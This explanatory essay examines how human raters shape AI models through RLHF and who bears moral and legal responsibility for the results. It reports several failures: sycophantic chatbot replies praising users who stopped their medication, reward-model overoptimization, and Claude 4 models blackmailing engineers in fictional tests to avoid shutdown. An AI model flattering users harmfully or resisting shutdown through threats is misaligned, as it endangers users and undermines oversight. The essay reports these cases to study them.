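# The moral and legal responsibility of human raters who shape AI models' values

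## Who the raters are and what responsibility can mean

Human raters are people whom AI companies pay, directly or through other firms, to judge what a model writes. They compare answers, write grading criteria, and try to provoke bad answers. Companies use these judgments to train and test models, so raters have some influence on what a chatbot treats as helpful, rude or dangerous. Neither ethics nor law has settled how much influence they have or what they owe to the people who later use the model.

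A rater might see a message from a user who has felt well for months on an antidepressant and plans to stop taking it this week, along with two possible replies. Reply A congratulates the user on taking charge of their health. Reply B warns that stopping suddenly can bring on withdrawal symptoms or a relapse, and suggests asking the prescriber about tapering off. The rater has a few minutes and some pages of instructions about tone, accuracy and safety. She finds B preachy, clicks on A, and moves on to the next pair. The company adds her choice to thousands of others and trains a model on them.

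The task is invented, but chatbots have produced replies like A. In April 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, withdrew an update after users complained that the model flattered them. Axios' *AI sycophancy* (2025) reports that people on Reddit discussed how the bot seemed to cheer on users who said they had stopped their medication, with lines such as "I am so proud of you." Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode describes similar praise for a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes part of the problem to a training signal built from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The parallel is loose here, because those clicks came from ordinary ChatGPT users whom nobody had paid or instructed.

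### The people and the companies

The rater in the medication task is an annotator, someone who compares, scores, labels or writes model answers under instructions. A red-teamer would try to make the model misbehave, perhaps by posing as a patient and coaxing it into telling them to stop their medication abruptly, so that the company could find and correct the fault. A domain expert brings professional knowledge. For example, a psychiatrist might list what any good answer about coming off an antidepressant must contain, and software can then use this list, called a rubric, to grade answers automatically.

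One person can do several of these kinds of work. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic says it engages workers through "data work platforms" for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. The workers described in Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) are professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, full-time employees with a side gig, and people with new advanced degrees and no job.

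The platforms are data vendors. They recruit and manage raters and sell the raters' work to developers, the companies that train and release models. Mercor, a large vendor, was founded in 2023 as a recruiting business. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), relaying a report by The Information, lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among Mercor's main customers and says that about 91% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from makers of foundation models.

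凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature whose title means roughly "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", describes a Mercor rater under the pseudonym Katya. She had worked in content marketing until AI took over much of that work. On her first project she joined several hundred people who invented questions a user might ask, wrote an ideal answer to each, and listed in detail what made the answer ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers then checked the result. Nobody told her whose model she was training or what for; the managers spoke only of "the client". The project ended within days. On her next project she judged conversations between a chatbot and real users for tone and for how well the bot followed instructions. Many of the users were apparently practising their English in Malaysia and Vietnam. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each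 week.

The usual chain runs from rater to vendor to developer to user, sometimes with another company before the user that has built the developer's model into its own product. Instructions travel the other way. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a book by a researcher who has trained many such models, describes how the developer usually finds a vendor and signs a contract. The two firms then agree on a long document of instructions with priorities and corner cases, and the vendor delivers the raters' judgments in weekly batches, typically over about six weeks for a smaller contract. Neither the rater nor the user takes part in negotiating the contract or the instructions.

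### How a choice enters training

A developer first trains a model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. This stage, called pre-training, produces a model that writes fluently but is not yet an assistant. When Lambert prompted a large pre-trained model with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it supplied George W. Bush and then continued with the governor of Florida, a gambling law and a treaty on plant varieties. Post-training is everything the developer does afterwards to turn such a model into one that answers the question and stops. In part of this process, the model learns to imitate good example answers, some of them written by people like Katya. In fields such as mathematics and programming, developers also use automatic checks of whether an answer is correct.

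The medication task belongs to another part, reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, breaks its simplest form into four steps:

1. Annotators rank different possible answers by some criterion, such as which is more helpful or less harmful.
2. If several annotators ranked the same answers, the developer combines their verdicts, for instance by majority.
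3. The developer uses the results to build a reward model, a second model that can give any answer a score.
4. The developer adjusts the original model so that it becomes more likely to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

Some newer methods skip the reward model and train directly on the comparisons. Developers also seldom run the procedure just once. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they keep updating the preference data (the record of which answers raters judged better), the safety policies and the reward models. They also mix in AI feedback (judgments that another model makes in place of a person). Lambert notes that the balance between human and AI judgments in the latest models is not public.

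Two features of the procedure matter for responsibility. First, a rater almost never saw the reply that a user eventually reads. She chose between two other texts, and the reward model generalized from her choices and those of other raters to new texts. Second, there is a fair chance that her choice was never used. Lambert expects developers to discard a larger share of early batches than of later ones because of poor quality, and thinks it likely that millions of dollars' worth of such data never reaches a final model. If her choice was used, its influence depended on the mathematics of the third and fourth steps.

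People who helped build expert systems were in a position similar to that of raters. In the mid-1980s, the Computer History Museum's *Expert Systems* exhibit text defined an expert system as a program that gave advice on a subject as a human expert might, by applying hundreds or thousands of if-then rules drawn from conversations with such experts. Knowledge engineers held those conversations and turned the answers into rules.

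### Four questions in one word

"Responsible" has several meanings. A storm can be responsible for a flood, a driver for a crash, a lifeguard for a stretch of beach, and an insurer for a bill. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished the senses along similar lines in the 1960s. Arguments about raters quickly go wrong when one person means that raters caused an outcome and another means that they had a duty of care.

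Who *caused* the outcome is a question of fact. The answer includes everyone whose action made a difference, even people who acted sensibly and could not have known better. An outcome can have hundreds of causes.

Whether someone deserves *blame* is a moral question about their conduct and state of mind. Whether it was their *job* to prevent the outcome depends on their role. Someone can hold that job before anything has gone wrong, and can fail at it without causing anything, like a lifeguard who never turns up. Courts and contracts determine who must *pay*, and that can be someone who had no part in the events.

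Philosophers have traditionally set two conditions on blame, which go back to Aristotle's discussion of voluntary action. The control condition is that people are to blame only for what was in their power, meaning that they could have acted differently and that doing so would have affected the result. The knowledge condition is that they must have understood what they were doing and what might come of it. Ignorance is an excuse unless it is the person's own fault. A nurse who gives the wrong dose because someone swapped the labels has an excuse, but one who did not read the label does not.

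Both conditions, control and knowledge, come in degrees, and raters tend to have little of either. An annotator controls what she clicks, but not the choice of replies on the screen, the wording of the instructions, how the developer combines her verdict with others, or whether the model is released. Her discretion, meaning how much room the instructions leave her to decide what counts as good, varies from project to project. Her knowledge is also incomplete. Katya, for example, did not know who the client was. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, written by the Communications Workers of America with the advocacy group TechEquity, lists unclear evaluation metrics, time pressure and inadequate training among US data workers' complaints about a lack of control over their work. The union is making a case for its members, and some projects are surely better run, but unclear metrics and poor training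 would weaken a charge of blame against the rater.

None of this fully excuses the rater. The rater in the medication task could read both replies and, even without medical training, could suspect that congratulating someone for stopping a prescription might end badly. Theories disagree about whether a small, half-informed contribution to a large harm still carries some share of the blame.

### The legal terms

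Negligence is the legal idea nearest to blame. Sullivan and Schweikart (2019), in *Are Current Tort Liability Doctrines Adequate for Addressing Injury Caused by AI?*, give the standard US definition: "conduct which falls below the standard established by law" to protect others from unreasonable risk of harm. An injured person who sues for negligence has to establish four elements:

- **Duty.** The defendant owed the injured person reasonable care.
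- **Breach.** The defendant took less care than that.
- **Causation.** The harm would not have happened without the breach, and was near enough to it, or foreseeable enough, for a court to hold the defendant to account.
- **Damage.** The person suffered a real injury or loss.

In a negligence claim against an annotator, only harm would be easy to prove. Duty is doubtful because she has no dealings with the user, and causation is hard to show because her ratings are combined with thousands of other people's in a reward model. Sullivan and Schweikart cite the legal scholar Matthew Scherer's worry that it may be unfair to blame the designer of one component who worked far away, and long before anyone completed and ran the system. That description fits an annotator fairly well. A domain expert might fare worse on breach, since courts compare a physician with a reasonable physician rather than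 a reasonable member of the public. It is unclear whether they would apply that standard to a physician grading chatbot answers at home.

Under product liability law, a manufacturer is liable for harm caused by a defective product, often without proof that it was careless. The defect can lie in the design, the manufacture or the warnings. If a court accepts that a chatbot is a product, this liability would tend to fall on the developer.

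Vicarious liability makes an employer liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong itself. The doctrine generally does not extend to independent contractors, and vendors commonly engage raters as contractors. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to 茄子.

An indemnity is a promise in a contract to cover another party's losses or legal costs. For example, a vendor might agree to pay for claims against a developer that arise from faulty data. This changes who pays without settling who did wrong.

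### The medication task again

Suppose the developer releases the model. A user tells it they plan to stop taking an antidepressant, reads a warm reply in the style of A, stops that day, and is in hospital two weeks later.

The rater who clicked on A is among the causes, if her batch was used in training. So are the other raters who liked encouraging answers, the engineers who decided how to use their ratings, and the user, who made the decision. Without her click, the reply would very likely have been the same.

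Someone other than the rater may be to blame. Suppose a manager at the vendor wrote the instructions, told annotators to reward encouragement, and left out medication even though a tester had raised it. He had the control and knowledge that the rater lacked, and most people would blame him well before her.

Preventing the harm was the developer's job, since only the developer saw the whole model before release. OpenAI accepted this in 2025. Some of its expert testers had felt that a model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company launched it because the users who had tried it liked it. OpenAI later said this was the wrong call, and wrote that interpreting user feedback correctly is "ultimately our responsibility". Such a public admission does not stop a company from contesting every claim for damages.

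The party that ends up paying could be someone else again. A court might find the product defective and order the developer to pay without finding anyone careless, and the developer might then recover the money from its insurer.

The answers would change if the person who clicked on A were a pharmacist whom the developer had hired specifically to catch dangerous advice about medicines. Catching such advice would then be partly her job, and she would know what harm the reply could do, so she could not excuse herself by saying she was only picking the friendlier one. She still would not be the one who decided to release the model.

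## How a rater's judgment enters a model, and how much one rater matters

When a rater chooses Reply A over Reply B, the developer receives a record of the user's message, the two replies and her choice, but not her reasons. The record is the same whether she thought B was wrong or thought it was sound but preachy. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an Anthropic tool that also recorded how strongly a rater preferred a reply, but the researchers discarded the weakest preferences and gave all the others equal weight.

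### From clicks to scores

To use these records in training, developers usually assume that every reply has a hidden score, r, and that the gap between two scores sets the chance that a rater prefers one reply to the other. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the standard formula in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Equal scores give 50%. A gap of 1 in A's favour gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%.

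The reward model supplies the scores. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, explain how OpenAI built one for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They took a language model, removed its final layer, and trained the rest to read a prompt and a reply and put out a single number. For each comparison the training program computes a loss, which measures how badly the scores fit the rater's choice:

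loss = −log( 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_chosen − r_rejected))) )

The loss is near zero when the chosen reply scores far above the other, and large when the other reply scores higher. Training lowers the average loss over all the comparisons. Differentiating the formula shows that each vote pulls on the margin between the two scores with a strength equal to the probability that the reward model currently assigns to the opposite verdict. If the reward model gives A a 70% chance, one more vote for A pulls with a strength of 0.3 and one more vote for B with a strength of 0.7. Each dissenting vote therefore has a stronger pull, though there are usually fewer of them.

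### From scores to behaviour

The next stage trains the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the quantity that this stage tries to maximize. In simplified notation it is the average, over prompts and answers, of:

r(answer) − β × log( p_new(answer) / p_original(answer) )

Here p_original is the probability of the answer before this stage began, and p_new is its probability now. The second term penalizes drifting away from the original model, and the developer sets β to control how heavy the penalty is.

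Developers need the penalty because a reward model is reliable only for text similar to what the raters compared. Bai and colleagues tested this by splitting their comparisons in half and training a separate reward model on each half. They then trained an assistant against one reward model and scored it with both. The two sets of scores stayed close up to about 150,000 training samples. Beyond that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other, which suggests that the assistant's scores had begun to rise because of quirks in one half of the data.

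In the best possible result of this stage, the new probability of an answer is proportional to its original probability times exp(r/β). The odds of the model writing answer A rather than answer B therefore change by a factor of exp((rA − rB)/β). If β is small, a slight preference for A among raters greatly increases those odds.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) solves this formula for the scores, so they can be calculated from the model itself. The margin between two replies is β times the difference in how far training has raised their log-probabilities. Rafailov and colleagues put that expression into the loss above and train the language model directly on the raters' choices. Leaving out the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning makes training simpler and more stable, according to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025). DPO still uses the raters' records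 and the Bradley-Terry assumption, and votes that contradict the model's current ranking still have a larger effect on training.

### What one changed vote does

Suppose ten raters judge the medication pair and seven choose A. If training adjusted the margin for this pair alone, the margin would settle where the votes' pulls balance. This happens when A's probability is 70%, because seven pulls of 0.3 toward A then equal three pulls of 0.7 toward B. The margin at that point is ln(7/3), about 0.85. If one of the seven switches to B, the margin falls by roughly half, to ln(6/4), about 0.41. With a thousand raters split 700 to 300, the margin is still 0.85, but one switched vote moves it by only about 0.005.

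The table shows how these margins affect the final model, assuming that the original model wrote only these two replies, each equally often, and that training reached the theoretical optimum.

| Votes for A and B | Learned margin | How often the model writes B if β = 1 | How often the model writes B if β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 to 3 | 0.847 | 30% | about 1 time in 4,800 |
| 6 to 4 | 0.405 | 40% | about 1 time in 59 |
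| 700 to 300 | 0.847 | 30% | about 1 time in 4,800 |
| 699 to 301 | 0.843 | 30.1% | about 1 time in 4,600 |

With β at 1, the model reproduces the vote, and users see the warning 30% of the time. With β at 0.1, the three dissenters have almost no effect on what users read. If one more rater switches from A to B at that setting, the warning becomes about eighty times more common, but a user will still almost certainly read A, and the engineer who chose β had more influence over that reply than the rater did.

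Some developers take a majority vote among raters and train only on the winning label. With five raters, one rater's vote changes the label only if the other four split two to two. If each of those four independently favours answer A with probability 0.6, the probability of a split is 6 × 0.6² × 0.4², or about 35%. If each favours A with probability 0.9, it falls to about 5%. A rater therefore has the most influence on questions that divide the other raters. The votes are probably not independent, though, because all five raters read the same instructions. A line telling them to reward encouragement could change several votes at once, which would give its author more influence than any one rater.

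Both examples are simpler than real training. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues had most comparisons labelled by just one contractor each. With no opposing vote, training on one such pair alone would widen the margin between the two replies' scores without limit. This doesn't happen in practice, partly because the reward model has to fit thousands of other comparisons with the same parameters. A click on A slightly raises the scores of other warm replies, and other raters' clicks on cautious replies counteract this. A rater's influence therefore depends on how many comparisons in the dataset raise a similar issue. One rater's preference for bullet points has little effect among thousands of other judgments about formatting, but a rater who happens to get the only three tasks about stopping a psychiatric drug may have considerable influence on that subject, probably without knowing it.

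### How many people there were in 2022

The two best-documented projects used few people. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through the freelance site Upwork and the data vendor Scale AI. They ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking four answers yields six pairs and ranking nine yields 36, but the training loss averaged over each prompt's pairs, so a long ranking counted no more than a short one. If the prompts had been divided equally, each contractor would have handled over 800, but Ouyang and colleagues do not report the actual division.

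The researchers tested how much the result depended on particular people. They split the contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four of them, and checked how well the models predicted the fifth group's choices. Accuracy was 69.6%, compared with 72.4% for contractors whose choices were in the training data. The reward models seem to have learned mainly what the contractors had in common. This is only partly reassuring, because the same screening test and instructions had shaped all the contractors.

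The work was much less evenly spread at Anthropic. Bai and colleagues found that roughly 20 crowdworkers had supplied about 80% of the data. They later built a group of around 30 "select" workers, who regularly received the high-priority tasks. Their three datasets contain about 162,000 comparisons in total. If 20 people had supplied 80% of those, each would have made about 6,500 choices on average.

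Every comparison had equal weight, so workers who produced more comparisons had more influence. About half of the select workers came from Upwork, where the company could pay by the hour, and the other half from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which paid by the task. The Mechanical Turk workers usually produced 80 to 85% of the group's comparisons in a week because they took on more tasks and their pay rewarded shorter conversations. As a result, their idea of a helpful answer counted four or five times as much as the Upwork workers' idea, though nobody had decided that it should.

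These workers also wrote the users' side of each conversation, which continued from whichever reply they picked. Their choice of topics therefore helped determine what the reward model could learn about.

Both were research projects with far fewer workers than the vendors supply today. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, complain that the major companies now obscure the details of how they collect human feedback.

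### Looking for raters' fingerprints

Juzek and Ward were studying why words such as "delve", "intricate" and "realm" suddenly became much more common in scientific writing after chatbots arrived. One popular explanation was that the raters caused the change, since many of them live in Africa and Southeast Asia, where such words might be more common in English.

Juzek and Ward first compared two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2, from before and after feedback training, by having each continue 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020. The later version used "nuanced" about 84 times as often as the earlier one, and "underscore" about 29 times as often. Feedback is not the only difference between the versions, so the researchers also ran an experiment. They recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South where English is widely used and showed them pairs of abstracts that matched in length and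 content, but one contained more of the suspect words. After the researchers excluded careless participants, 4,039 ratings remained, and 52.4% of them favored the abstract with more of those words.

Raters would not notice a preference that slight in themselves, but it could still affect the model. Under the formulas above, it corresponds to a margin of about 0.10. With β at 0.1, a model that started out equally likely to write either version would end up writing the wordier one about 72% of the time. No single rater could have prevented this by being more careful.

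The evidence against the raters is still incomplete. The result reversed for pairs in which the wordier abstract contained "nuanced", the word with the largest increase, and only 46.6% preferred that version. Participants may have learned to recognize the word as a sign of AI. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), an earlier paper by the same researchers, had found hints that people react differently to "delve" than to other overused words, and the new experiment excluded the best-known examples. The researchers also say that nobody has yet substantiated the dialect theory. Raters might favour these words because they are young, or because someone skimming an unfamiliar text takes a learned word as a sign of quality. If the second explanation is right, the task itself would be the cause, and hiring other people would not help.

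In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) tried to find raters' values in the data. They drew up seven categories of human values from the philosophical literature, sorted 6,501 texts from Anthropic's published preference data by hand, and trained a classifier to sort the rest and two other datasets. Their attempt ran into difficulty because the two categories concerned with information and knowledge together dominated all three datasets, and knowledge alone made up 78% of one. Justice and the rights of people and animals came last in all three.

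The audit probably measured what the conversations were about, rather than whether the raters cared more about information than about justice. In the Anthropic data, "wisdom and knowledge" accounted for 33.84% of the answers that raters chose and 33.71% of those they rejected, while justice and rights accounted for 1.76% of both. If raters had been selecting for these values, the percentages should differ between chosen and rejected answers. The classifier also read at most 128 tokens (roughly a hundred words) of each text, and the two texts in a pair are identical up to the last reply, so in long conversations it may never have reached the part that the rater judged.

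The audit found some individual choices that look bad. Asked how to make society less beneficial to women, one model reply proposed calling them "Wombo", and a rater chose it. Even this choice is weak evidence about the rater, because raters had to pick one of two replies and the other may have been worse.

### Scoring a single comparison

Influence functions come closer to measuring an individual rater's effect. They estimate how a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more, without retraining the model. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee et al., 2025) applies them to reward models, using a small validation set of comparisons that the researchers trust. For each comparison in the training data, the method estimates whether more weight on it would raise or lower the reward model's loss on the trusted set, and it counts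 the comparison as harmful if the loss would rise.

In a first test, they took 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's data and planted errors by reversing 6.56% of the labels to favour longer replies or, in another version, 4.17% to favour flattering ones. A planted length error scored worse than an untouched comparison about 80% of the time, and a planted flattery error about 71% of the time. Guessing would give 50%.

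The researchers then had human judges check the original labels on the 100 comparisons with the most harmful scores. The judges found 47 mislabelled, against 13 in a random 100. The scores are therefore useful for cleaning up a dataset, but they would be poor evidence against a rater, since the judges considered 38 of the 100 labels correct and another 15 comparisons a tie. The scores also depend on which examples the researchers trust. The trusted set here favoured concise replies, and a different set would have given other comparisons the most harmful scores.

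The technique scores individual comparisons rather than the people who made them. Each record in this study contains a prompt, two replies and a label, but doesn't identify who made the choice. The study includes an expert, Alice, who helps a novice, Bob, improve, but both are simulated. A company that kept worker numbers with its data could add up the scores for each worker. The computation is feasible, since 100,000 comparisons took about 11 hours of preparation and a minute and a half of scoring. Min and colleagues warn that the error may grow with the size of the model. Their estimates also cover only the reward model, not the reinforcement learning that follows.

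### The path in 2026

Developers still collect comparisons, but three newer routes have changed whose judgment carries weight.

An expert-written rubric gives one person's judgment more weight than a general annotator's, but over a narrower range of questions. Suppose a psychiatrist writes a rubric on coming off antidepressants that gives three of its ten points to any answer that advises talking to the prescriber first. Her criteria then decide the grade of every answer the model gives to those prompts, perhaps many thousands. If she leaves out the advice about the prescriber, there are no other raters' scores to offset the omission, although a reviewer may catch it.

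AI feedback reduces the influence of annotators, who no longer see the individual answers. In the method as Rafailov and colleagues described it in 2023, a model trained on human feedback produced further preference data, and people supplied only a written rubric for it to follow. The earlier raters still have influence, because the judging model applies the preferences it learned from them, including ones they didn't know they had, to every new comparison. No single rater controls this influence, but the person who writes the rubric can change a whole batch of verdicts by changing a sentence.

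A written constitution concentrates influence further. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the character and values that Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. According to Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) on *Scaling Laws*, a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare, the document is 20,000 words long, and Anthropic uses it in both supervised learning, where a model imitates example texts, and reinforcement learning.

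*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes such training in unusual detail. The team was trying to fix a failure of the Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional test scenarios to avoid being shut down. One remedy was to train on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice. The team split the constitution into sections and generated a scenario for each. Claude drafted the user's message, revised it, wrote a reply, and then rewrote the reply using the relevant section of the constitution. None of these steps requires a rater's verdict. In experiments on an older model, this training reduced bad behaviour in the tests to about 1%. Without the final rewrite, it stayed at 19%.

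In other experiments they trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, all written by models. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. A sentence in the constitution can thus reach the model through many generated texts, so the people who wrote it have far more influence than any annotator. But their control is loose, because models interpret the sentence when generating those texts, and Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document. They also warn that narrow lessons can generalise. A model that learns to always recommend professional help on emotional topics might put protecting itself ahead of helping the person. A rubric that rewards every mention of a doctor could presumably have the same effect.

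Raters' preferences are still part of the process. Kutasov and colleagues mention that Anthropic uses a preference model, its name for a reward model, in RLHF. When they used this model's scores to select training examples for the blackmail problem, the results were worse than with an AI judge following written instructions. They think the preference model was poorly calibrated for such situations.

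### What can be traced to one person

A developer or vendor that keeps worker accounts can find out who made a particular choice. Anthropic could do this in 2022, at least for its own crowdworkers, because Bai and colleagues identified the most prolific of them and banned a few for very poor work. A developer can also check whether a comparison went into the final training set and estimate its effect on a reward model.

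Authorship of a written standard is easier to establish. *Claude's Constitution* names five people, two of them as lead authors, along with "several Claude models" and many other contributors. One of the lead authors, Joe Carlsmith, gave a talk at Yale Law School in March 2026 about writing such documents. Raters seldom get public credit. An exception is *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an OpenAI paper that thanks its contractors by name, but the list does not show who made which judgment. A vendor could in principle record who wrote each line of a rubric, which would bring a domain expert closer to the position of a named author.

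Nobody can trace a sentence a model writes back to one annotator's click. The direct test would be to retrain the model without her comparisons and see whether the sentence still appears. For a large model this is very expensive, and the result would be hard to interpret, because two training runs on the same data can produce different models and the same model can give different answers to the same question.

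Some failures are also not caused by any rater's judgment. Kutasov and colleagues considered whether Claude 4's training had accidentally rewarded something like blackmail, and concluded that this was largely not the cause. Nearly all of the feedback data used to make the model helpful and harmless came from ordinary chats, with no examples of the model acting on its own with tools. The raters had never seen the situation in which the model failed, because the company had not yet shown it to them.

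## What raters are told to judge, and whose judgment it then is

The annotator who clicked on the warm reply in the medication task could have been doing any of several jobs. Her click would look the same in each, but who would have to justify it depends on the job. If her instructions told her to reward encouragement, she was applying someone else's standard. If the developer wanted to find out which reply gave sound medical advice, she was a poor witness because she had no medical training. If the developer had drawn her at random from the public and promised to follow the panel's vote, she was more like a juror.

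Coyne calls these roles extension, evidence and authority. He argues that companies rarely make clear which one they have in mind, although it affects whom they should hire, what they should ask raters and when they may overrule the answers.

### Three jobs behind one click

In the extension role, an annotator answers as the developer's researchers would if they had time to judge every case. If the researchers think an answer is wrong, they can replace it, because it only stood in for theirs.

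In the evidence role, a rater tells the researchers something they don't know, such as the safe dose of a drug or whether most people in a community would find a phrase offensive. The researchers may still reach a different conclusion, but it would be irrational to ignore what she told them.

In the authority role, the raters' verdict binds the developer because of who the raters are, whether or not they know best. Coyne doubts that a single annotator could have that authority. A group might, if it were a random or representative sample of the population and the developer had agreed to be bound by its verdict. He compares such a group to a "mini-legislature", which can settle a dispute without claiming to have found the correct answer.

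Coyne recommends a different way of running the project for each role, and he treats evidence about facts separately from evidence about a community:

| Role | Whom to choose | A suitable question | How to check and combine the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the researchers would | "Which best fits company policy?" | Compare them with the researchers' own answers; a majority vote is usually enough |
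| Evidence about facts | People with relevant expertise | "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" | See whether raters agree; a majority vote is usually enough |
| Evidence about a community | A representative sample, or people who know the community's views well | "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" | Expect disagreement, and keep the percentages |
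| Authority | A random, representative group | "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" | Expect disagreement, and choose a voting rule that is fair |

Many real instructions could fit any row of the table. OpenAI asked the contractors on InstructGPT to make sure answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". The contractors had to guess whether to judge by OpenAI's policy, their own opinion or the public's. Coyne calls the likely result fragmentation, a dataset in which different raters answered different questions. He thinks it may partly explain why raters in published projects so often disagree.

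In most other respects, InstructGPT is a clear case of extension. The researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences". They drafted the instructions, answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room, and chose contractors partly for agreeing with them.

In 2022, Anthropic's researchers instead let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit", and selected them for the sophistication and variety of their conversations. Coyne classes this as evidence, because the researchers hoped to benefit from the "wisdom of the crowd". But it fits that category only loosely, because the researchers also said that their goal was to evaluate training techniques, and almost any consistent standard would have served that purpose. They also discussed hard cases with the workers on Slack, which Coyne thinks diluted the workers' independent judgment.

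His example of authority is jury learning, a method that Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022 for tasks such as detecting toxic comments. Their software models every annotator in a dataset individually, but the annotators do not vote on new comments themselves. The person using the software picks the jury, deciding which people or groups should determine the verdict and in what proportions. Gordon and colleagues openly defend this as a choice, since no classifier can make every user happy.

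### Can a developer hand responsibility over?

Coyne argues that the developer keeps all the responsibility for harm under the extension model. The other two models spread responsibility to some degree, because they give the developer a reason not to interfere. The developer can say that it had good grounds to trust the experts, or that it had no right to overrule the public's representatives. Coyne suggests that it may be better to keep responsibility with developers, so that somebody still has to answer for the harm.

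Even when raters are supposed to extend the developer's judgment, the developer does not bear all the responsibility for their ratings. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) quotes a contractor for several AI companies who either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst, sometimes to sabotage the training. Those choices were the contractor's own and did not extend the developer's judgment, though the developer may be at fault for failing to notice them.

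Some developers may want the excuse without giving up control. A company could describe its raters as independent experts or representatives of the public while choosing people who agree with its staff and overriding them when they don't. Coyne calls this "responsibility laundering". He adapted the term from "agency laundering", which Rubel, Castro and Pham introduced in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (2019) to criticise companies and public bodies that use automated systems to evade responsibility.

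They build their definition on a small example that involves no technology. The chair of a university department wants to abolish phlogiston studies and has the power to do so, but she fears the anger of the phlogistologists. She therefore gives the decision to a committee of people who she knows want the subject gone. When the phlogistologists complain, she tells them it was the committee's decision. Rubel and colleagues identify five conditions that make this laundering:

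1. She is morally responsible for some area, in this case the curriculum.
2. She makes sure that some other person, group or process helps to cause what happens there.
3. She presents it as having morally relevant qualities, such as neutrality or reliability.
4. This obscures how much of the outcome she caused herself.
5. As a result, she fails to account adequately for events that she is responsible for.

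Abolishing the subject may have been a good decision. The wrong is that her colleagues can no longer ask for her real reasons, because she appears only to have appointed a committee. In a second version, she also expects the committee to abolish the subject, but she appoints it because she believes the department should be governed democratically. She has laundered nothing in that case, because appointing the committee is all she has to explain.

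Companies can make the same excuse. Rubel and colleagues discuss Uber's practice of raising fares when demand is high. Uber's co-founder Travis Kalanick said of it, "The market is setting the price," but Uber had built the system that turned demand into a price. A developer who explained a flattering chatbot by saying that raters liked flattery would be making a similar excuse, since the developer had chosen the raters and the question and decided how to use the answers. In 2025, OpenAI instead accepted that interpreting user feedback was its own job.

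The authority model looks doubtful because it is hard to see what independence raters have left when the developer writes the question, selects the raters and decides how to combine their votes. Coyne replies that governments also create independent agencies and then avoid interfering with them, and that a developer could in principle do the same once it had set up the process.

The comparison works only if the developer cannot quietly take back the decision. An independent agency often has statutory backing, and a minister who overrides it usually has to do so in public. A developer can discard a batch, reword the question and rerun it, or give the scores less weight in training, without anyone outside knowing. To resemble the honest chair, the developer would have to announce beforehand how it would choose the raters and count their votes, and then train on the result, even one it disliked.

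Collective Constitutional AI comes closer to this than jury learning does. An outside group, chosen perhaps for being representative, selects the principles, and a model applies them to individual answers. The people in the group make the important choice, and they know what they are choosing. The developer still decides whom to ask and whether to release the resulting model, and it has to answer for those decisions, just as the honest chair has to explain why she appointed a committee.

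Responsibility that the developer gives up also doesn't necessarily pass to the raters, because blame requires knowledge as well as control. An annotator who thinks she is doing paid piecework has not knowingly agreed to help decide an AI model's values. A badly designed process could therefore reduce the developer's responsibility without making anyone else responsible.

### How much room the instructions leave

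How far a verdict is the rater's own also depends on how closely her instructions define a good answer. *The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes prescriptive projects, which use detailed guidelines to put one set of beliefs into the data, from descriptive projects, which leave the key terms undefined to collect many people's views. OpenAI's guidelines for rating book summaries were so prescriptive that they included a preference for the present tense. At the other extreme, one research team asked people how far an edit improved a response "in terms of alignment with human values", and left them to work out what that meant. Google's instructions for LaMDA, an earlier chatbot, fell in between. They based the definition of safety on the company's AI principles but also asked raters to use their common sense.

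Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, tried to measure this latitude. They take a list of principles and work out which of two answers each one favours. If at least one principle favours one answer and none favours the other, the rater has no discretion. If principles conflict, she has to decide which matters more. If no principle favours either answer, she can choose as she likes, and nobody can use the list to explain her choice.

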